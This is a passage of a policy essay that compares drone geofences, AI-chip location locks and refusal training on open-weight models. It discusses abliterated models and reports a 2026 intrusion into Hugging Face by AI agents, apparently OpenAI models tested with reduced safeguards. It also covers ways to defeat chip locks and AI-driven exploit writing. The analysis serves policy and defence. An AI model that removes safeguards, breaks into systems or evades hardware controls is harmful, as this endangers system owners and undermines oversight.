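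The best practical example is from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers with a leading commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on its own machines, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

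Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave more detail at a technology conference in Helsinki that November. According to ETN's Finnish report on his talk, *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, he said the company tried several models before turning to an open one, which it could adapt for security research. He also acknowledged that the qualities making open models useful to defenders can help attackers.

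The episode is good evidence that defenders sometimes need quick access to a model that won't refuse them. It gives less support to publishing altered models for everyone. The reports don't say that Hugging Face used an abliterated version of GLM 5.2, and a commercial provider could have solved the refusal problem by approving security teams in advance. Advance approval would have helped with confidentiality only if the provider also let those teams run the model on their own machines.

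OpenAI later confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test for which the company had reduced some safeguards, Kumari recounts in *Decoded*. Those models were not open, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, NVIDIA and other technology companies formed an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence, Help Net Security reported.

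Companies on both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA benefits when more people run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and competes with Z.ai. *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) argues that fears about open weights are at least as much about winning the AI race at home as about safety.

This is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the industry, such as CAISI's rating of GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. On harder tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. The alarm about GLM-5.3 is therefore based on its unusual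 ability as well as its weak safeguards, and does not necessarily apply to every open model.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept comparable abilities out of circulation only briefly, but it gave defenders time to find flaws before attackers could use a similar model. How much such a delay helps depends on how many of those flaws software companies fix.

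### Evidence of actual misuse

The few known examples of people misusing altered models are mostly anecdotes. WXXI News reports that several people on the social network X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how to destroy a well-known building with explosives. A user on a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing safeguards to another user who wanted help with scam calls.

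These cases show interest in misuse but little more. The person in the chat room may have been boasting, and there is no indication that the AI's answer was correct or that anyone acted on it. The forum recommendation doesn't show that anybody used an altered model to make a scam call.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, worries more about the encouragement these models give than about the information. He said that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful praise, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. Tests that count correct answers to technical questions would not detect this danger, and nobody has yet measured how often it happens outside demonstrations.

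Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 as a sign that the dangers "aren't hypothetical". The tests are strong evidence of what the model can do. But Anthropic ran them in isolated environments, with skilled researchers, so the tests don't show that criminals have successfully used an altered version.

The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to be cautious about blaming open models. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the attackers might have used either an unrestricted open-weight model or a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed. Without OpenAI's records, outsiders might still suspect an open model.

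Misuse of closed models is easier to discover than misuse of open ones. CBS News refers to a revelation in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. A company that hosts a model can search its records for such cases, but nobody holds equivalent records for downloaded copies. Comparing the number of known cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are. Criminal investigations may eventually provide better evidence, because police who seize a suspect's computer can examine the model and any saved conversations on it.

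## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Schneier predicted in 2015 that drone no-fly zones would fail in the same way as the locks on music and films. Rohlf (2024), in a blog post on governing AI through hardware, draws the same parallel for AI chips and calls the proposed controls "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management. The ACLU drew a wider lesson from geofences about who should write the rules. None of the three uses DJI's experience to predict what will happen to chips or open-weight models. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines their comparisons with the later drone record.

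### The argument from precedent

1. People who possess a device can attack its built-in limit for as long as they like.
2. Once somebody finds a bypass, it works on every copy of the product.
3. The vendor cannot reliably repair copies it has already sold.
4. Enough people want to escape the limit to pay for finding and distributing a bypass.
5. The vendor will drop the limit when maintaining it becomes a burden.

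If all five are true, the limit will soon restrain only people who don't try to bypass it, and the vendor may eventually remove it for them too.

The premises describe DJI's geofence fairly well, although Coptersafe needed different products for different aircraft and DJI's patches did reach owners who let their drones update. The premises also describe two separate ways a limit can fail, since users can defeat it or the vendor can withdraw it. DJI withdrew its hard blocks in the United States, and a chip vendor might likewise withdraw a lock that no smuggler could break.

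### The premises applied to AI chips

Chip smugglers have as much time to defeat a safeguard as DJI's customers had, and they can absorb the loss of a few chips while practising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND finding that the security features already on NVIDIA's H100 do not protect the processor's operation from physical attack.

The owner also controls the network around the chip. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that sells security hardware, told Semiconductor Engineering that a private data centre could impersonate the servers a chip contacts to work out its position, which is a problem for any lock that relies on the chip to locate itself. Authenticated messages would solve this, so it's more a reason to design location locks carefully than proof that they can't work.

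The same bypass would work on every chip if it exploited a shared firmware flaw, but not if it required extracting each chip's own key. According to *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019), a study of programmable chips, invasive physical attacks need expensive equipment and destroy the device.

Destroying the device is an even bigger drawback for a smuggler, who would have the key but no working chip to use it with. A smuggler therefore needs a method that leaves the chip intact. Ansari thinks well-resourced groups could infer the key from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions with commercially available tools, but he expects them to do so selectively and not on an industrial scale.

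Flaws in chip safeguards could be patched more reliably than flaws in drone safeguards. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that stops a chip from running unless its firmware is valid and up to date. DJI's pilots could keep old firmware by staying offline, but a chip with this module would stop working if its owner did the same. This requires a chip that can block its own operation. A chip that only reports its status could run old firmware indefinitely, though the server receiving its reports could reject them and mark the chip as unverified. Updates also can't fix a flaw in the silicon, and a flaw in the module might let the owner refuse the patch.

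Buyers who want to bypass safeguards on AI chips have much more money than drone owners did. C4ADS (2026) describes chips reaching China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and the corporate network behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. Coptersafe's customers paid a few hundred dollars each, while a business on the importer's scale could pay for a laboratory to develop a bypass.

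It is harder to predict whether safeguards on AI chips would be withdrawn. The Chip Security Act would stop NVIDIA from dropping a required check, but the Commerce Department could accept a weak one. NVIDIA calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", so it would probably be reluctant to operate any lock the government imposed.

The drone precedent is a strong argument against a chip lock whose security depends on shared firmware, but a much weaker one against a check that uses a separate key in each chip, if the keys are well protected.

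### The premises applied to open-weight models

The premises about possession, copying, repair and demand fit open-weight models even better than they fit drones. An open-weight model has no vendor key to bypass, and a copy of an altered file works as well as the first one. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome.

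A hosted model is easier to repair than an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model which, according to Casper and colleagues, people download more than 3 million times a month.

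Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is much firmer evidence of harm than the anecdotes about modified text models. It shows that a group with a strong motive will adopt modified open models that give it what it wants, though it doesn't show how often people misuse text models.

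The premise about companies withdrawing safeguards hardly applies to open-weight models. Refusal training needs no maintenance after release, so the developer has no equivalent of the million unlock requests DJI had to handle. A developer could leave refusal training out of its next model, but users can already remove it from models that have been released.

The argument doesn't apply to filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because filtering limits what the model learns rather than restricting its use of what it already knows. A filtered model is more like a drone with motors too weak to reach an airliner than one whose software limits its altitude. The drone's owner could fit stronger motors, and an attacker can train a filtered model on the missing subject, but either takes more work than turning off a software restriction.

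### The three cases compared

| | DJI geofence | Exported AI chip | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The pilot | A data centre, reseller or smuggler | Anyone who downloads it |
| Must it contact the vendor? | No | Not for a location check, though silence is noticeable; yes for a renewable licence | No |
| Can the vendor patch a bypass? | Only on drones that update | Firmware yes, if the owner updates; hardware no | Only in future releases |
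| Does one bypass serve every copy? | Yes, on aircraft with the same firmware | Yes for a shared flaw, no for a separate key in each chip | Yes |
| What does a replacement cost? | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | About $37,500 in the Russian smuggling case | Nothing |
| Who is the likely attacker? | Hobbyists and working pilots; soldiers in wartime | Smuggling networks, possibly with state help | Anyone, including people who only download an altered copy |
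| How much harm does one failure do? | Usually none, at worst an air crash | Very little for one chip, a lot for thousands | Depends on the model's abilities, and the altered copy can spread |

How often a safeguard can fail and still be useful depends on how much harm a single failure can do. A geofence that stops half of all careless flights into an airport's airspace prevents roughly half of the danger from those flights. A location check that leads investigators to half of a smuggler's chips is also useful. But a safeguard on an open-weight model that stops 99 people out of 100 achieves little if the last one publishes a copy with the safeguard removed.

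Attackers can also experiment more freely when replacements are cheap. Someone who damages a model's weights can delete the file and start again, but a smuggler who damages ten chips loses about $375,000.

### What a bypass costs for each unit

The average cost of unlocking a unit is F/N + v, where F is the cost of finding a bypass, N is the number of units that share it, and v is the cost of applying it to each one. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any real attack, and all set F at $100,000.

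| Cost of applying the bypass (v) | 100 units | 10,000 units | 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, for a modification fitted to each device | $1,200 | $210 | $200.10 |
| $0, for a freely copied file | $1,000 | $10 | $0.10 |
| $20,000, for a separate physical attack on each chip | $21,000 | $20,010 | $20,000.10 |

Altered model weights belong in the middle row. Users would have paid to store and run the original model anyway, so the alteration adds almost nothing to that cost. As more people download the altered copy, each person's share of F shrinks towards zero. Even if a better safeguard raised F to $10 million, that would be only $10 each for a million users. In practice, most of them would pay nothing, because the person who altered the model gave it away.

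A smuggler weighs the cost of a bypass against his profit. Suppose he expects to make $10,000 on each of 10,000 chips. If each chip needed a separate attack costing about $20,000, he would lose money. If the chips shared a flaw that cost nothing to exploit, he would still profit as long as finding it cost less than $100 million. This is why Rohlf wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A designer gains more by making each chip's key expensive to extract than by making one shared secret moderately hard to find.

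The formula leaves out failed attempts and the risk of prison, so it makes the physical attack look too cheap. If one attempt in five ruined a $37,500 chip, the cost of each working chip would rise from about $20,000 to about $34,400. But $20,000 could be far too high for a method that reads keys without opening the chip, because the equipment would be reusable.

A state might still pay to unlock 10,000 chips, which at $20,010 each would cost about $200 million, a little over half the price of the chips. Ansari nevertheless considers it economically implausible for even a state to attack thousands of chips one by one. Time may be as much of an obstacle as money. A laboratory that finished two chips a day would need almost 14 years to unlock 10,000, though ten such laboratories could do it in under a year and a half.

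Ansari worries more about a state inserting a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging. The weakness would affect the whole production run and bring v back to nearly zero.

If an AI chip will not run without the latest firmware, each patch can force attackers to find a new flaw. People who modified DJI drones avoided this by reinstalling old firmware. Someone who has altered an open-weight model's weights to remove its safeguards never has to find a second bypass for that model.

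### Limits that stop only honest users

In replies to Schneier's 2015 post, several readers said the geofence was there to keep honest people honest. One added that it would stop people from claiming they had flown somewhere by accident. Another thought the Secret Service could now assume that anyone flying near the White House was hostile. That assumption went too far, since the update was optional and covered only some aircraft, but bypassing a geofence can still be evidence of intent.

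The readers' reply defends the geofence well, because careless pilots were a large part of the problem. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, also reported a concern that dropping the geofence would help pilots with bad intentions. Some of those pilots presumably wouldn't have bothered to bypass it. Executives of companies that sell defences against drones were among the people voicing such concerns, and these executives had an interest in emphasising the threat.

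Drone safeguards can be justified by the honest mistakes they prevent, but that argument does little to justify chip controls, because honest buyers don't smuggle. A check on chips might catch a reseller who never asked who his customers were, but it is only worthwhile if it also makes deliberate smuggling harder.

Refusal training may work more like a geofence for people who don't know that altered copies exist, but this benefit shrinks as those copies become easier to find. Removing a model's refusals on a home computer also gives others no sign of intent, whereas a broken seal on a chip might.

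### States and hobbyists

DJI's first zones may have lasted about four years, but that is very little evidence of how long a chip would resist a state laboratory. Rohlf raises a similar doubt about the iPhone, whose built-in security CNAS cites as a success. He argues that anyone trying to escape export controls would invest far more than people who unlock phones, so designers should assume that attackers will find and use every flaw.

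Ansari answers, much as IAPS does, that how secure a safeguard needs to be should depend on the attacker. He thinks it should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and should leave evidence when a state tampers with a chip. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody can inspect the chip. Inspectors could check the seals in a Malaysian data centre, or in a country that had agreed to inspections by treaty, but not on a chip that smugglers had already delivered to a Chinese military laboratory. CNAS recommends tamper-evident chips for places where occasional inspections are possible.

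The objection about states therefore rules out relying on a chip lock in a hostile country that allows no inspections. It is weaker against checks meant to catch smugglers in third countries. It hardly matters for open-weight models, because people with far fewer resources than a state already remove their safeguards.

### Reporting where blocking fails

In 2015 the ACLU suggested that if drones broadcast a registration number, built-in geofences might become less necessary. But it also noted that the broadcast would prevent activists from filming the police anonymously with drones. Chip owners could raise a similar privacy objection, though a company running a data centre has a weaker claim to anonymity than a protester.

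Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", while a remote shutdown could add one. Mike Borza of Synopsys, a chip-design company, doubted that geofencing would work, because people who wanted to keep using their devices could easily defeat it. He was discussing devices that find their position from wireless signals, so his criticism applies less to a data-centre chip that exchanges signed messages with a server.

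A chip that reports a failed check but keeps working also gives lawful owners much less reason to pay for a bypass. By contrast, many of the pilots DJI blocked had a lawful reason to fly, and Coptersafe could sell to them. If reporting instead of blocking cut the number of buyers from 10,000 to 500, each buyer's share of a $100,000 bypass would rise from $10 to $200. That would hurt a small seller of bypasses, but a smuggler with 8,000 chips could pay the full $100,000 himself.

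*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes combining reporting with blocking, using chips that would report their location, need periodic authorisation and lock themselves if someone tampered with them. As with offline licensing, a smuggler could not get around this just by stopping his chips from reporting, but it might also block lawful customers' machines. If that happened often, honest data centre operators would have the same reason to want a bypass as people who fly DJI drones for work.

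A downloaded model doesn't send reports to anyone, and Ansari notes that people can remove or forge information about where an open model came from. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers offer partial access before releasing the weights. While the model stays on the developer's server, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards. It can't monitor copies that people download later, so it has to learn enough during the partial-access period to decide whether to release the weights at all.

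### Buyers who choose unrestricted products

Rohlf points out that chip controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful processor has them, because a hostile buyer will get computing power wherever it is easiest to obtain. He notes that China signalled in 2024 that it would start at least 18 semiconductor projects. Buyers could also use older American chips made before any new safeguard.

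Those older chips would be around for a long time. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough protected chips to be in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

DJI's sales give this objection little support. Its drones had geofences for more than a decade while, according to Welsh, competitors left theirs off. Yet when DJI dropped the hard blocks, Commercial UAV News put its share of drones operating in the United States at 70% to 80%. Customers evidently tolerated the limits in return for a good product, though many rarely met a block or could get one lifted for free. A chip buyer who feared a remote shutdown might be less willing to accept limits.

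Rivals also need somewhere to make their chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. If that is true, Huawei, the best-known Chinese alternative, still depended partly on a supply chain that the United States and its allies can influence. That dependence could fade, and Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. A location check that leaves chips running should spur less of this innovation than a lock that disables them.

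Unrestricted models already exist, and users can switch to them for free. A developer that used TAR and accepted the resulting loss of general knowledge in its model would also give honest users a reason to choose a competitor. Even a safeguard that worked perfectly on one company's models would do little to prevent misuse if an equally capable model without it was available elsewhere.

### AI and the time needed to find a bypass

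The hackers who broke drone safeguards in 2017 did not have today's AI systems. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* describes a briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on Claude Mythos, an AI model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) without human guidance. Digital Today reports research in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks.

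Attackers have been getting faster for years. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects figures from the security company Mandiant on how long after a patch the typical exploited flaw was attacked. A negative number means the attack came before the patch.

| Period | Days from patch to attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

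Most of this fall came before the AI models of 2026, so they can't have caused it. The figures also leave out the many flaws that nobody attacked. They do show that a forecast based on 2017 would have been too slow for ordinary software even without Mythos. Individual cases from 2026 are faster than the older averages. Digital Today reports that the first real attack on a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed. For another program, Marimo, it took under ten hours.

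AI would shorten some intervals in the drone record more than others. It could probably help a lot with the kind of analysis that let other hackers copy Coptersafe's software. After DJI's patch, however, the modifiers reinstalled old firmware, which left little for AI to speed up. For part of the roughly four years before the first reported bypass, perhaps nobody was trying very hard.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had used an AI coding assistant to study how his DJI robot vacuum communicated with the company's servers. He wanted to steer it with a game controller. The servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could see through their cameras. According to DroneXL (2026), the fault lay in DJI's servers, which let any logged-in device read other devices' messages.

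Azdoufal's case shows AI helping one owner understand a private system whose maker had given him no documentation. It is also a warning for chip tracking, because a similar mistake on a reporting server could expose the locations of all the chips at once, however well each chip protected its key. The case is poor evidence about how long a firmware lock would last, because Azdoufal did not break one.

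In the cost model, AI mainly reduces F, the cost of finding a shared flaw. If F fell from $100,000 to $1,000, a smuggler with 100 chips would pay $10 per chip instead of $1,000. A separate physical attack on each of those chips would still cost more than $20,000. AI might eventually make physical attacks cheaper too, by helping to interpret measurements from a chip, but the evidence from 2026 is about software.

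Chip designers can use the same AI systems to search their own code for flaws before a product goes on sale, and they have the source code and design documents. After release, however, a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and a smuggler would not want to install it. If a chip's licence lasted 30 days and an AI system needed ten hours to build an exploit from the patch, the smuggler would have up to four weeks to use the exploit before the old licence ran out. Shorter licences would reduce that time, but failed renewals would then shut down more lawful data centres.

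The 2017 intervals therefore overestimate how long locks that depend on firmware would last. They are a poor guide to keys that take physical work on every chip to extract, and could be too long or too short. AI can save little time in removing refusals from open-weight models, because that is already quick. The greater danger is that a smuggler could use an altered open-weight model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3, to help attack chip firmware when a hosted model would refuse.
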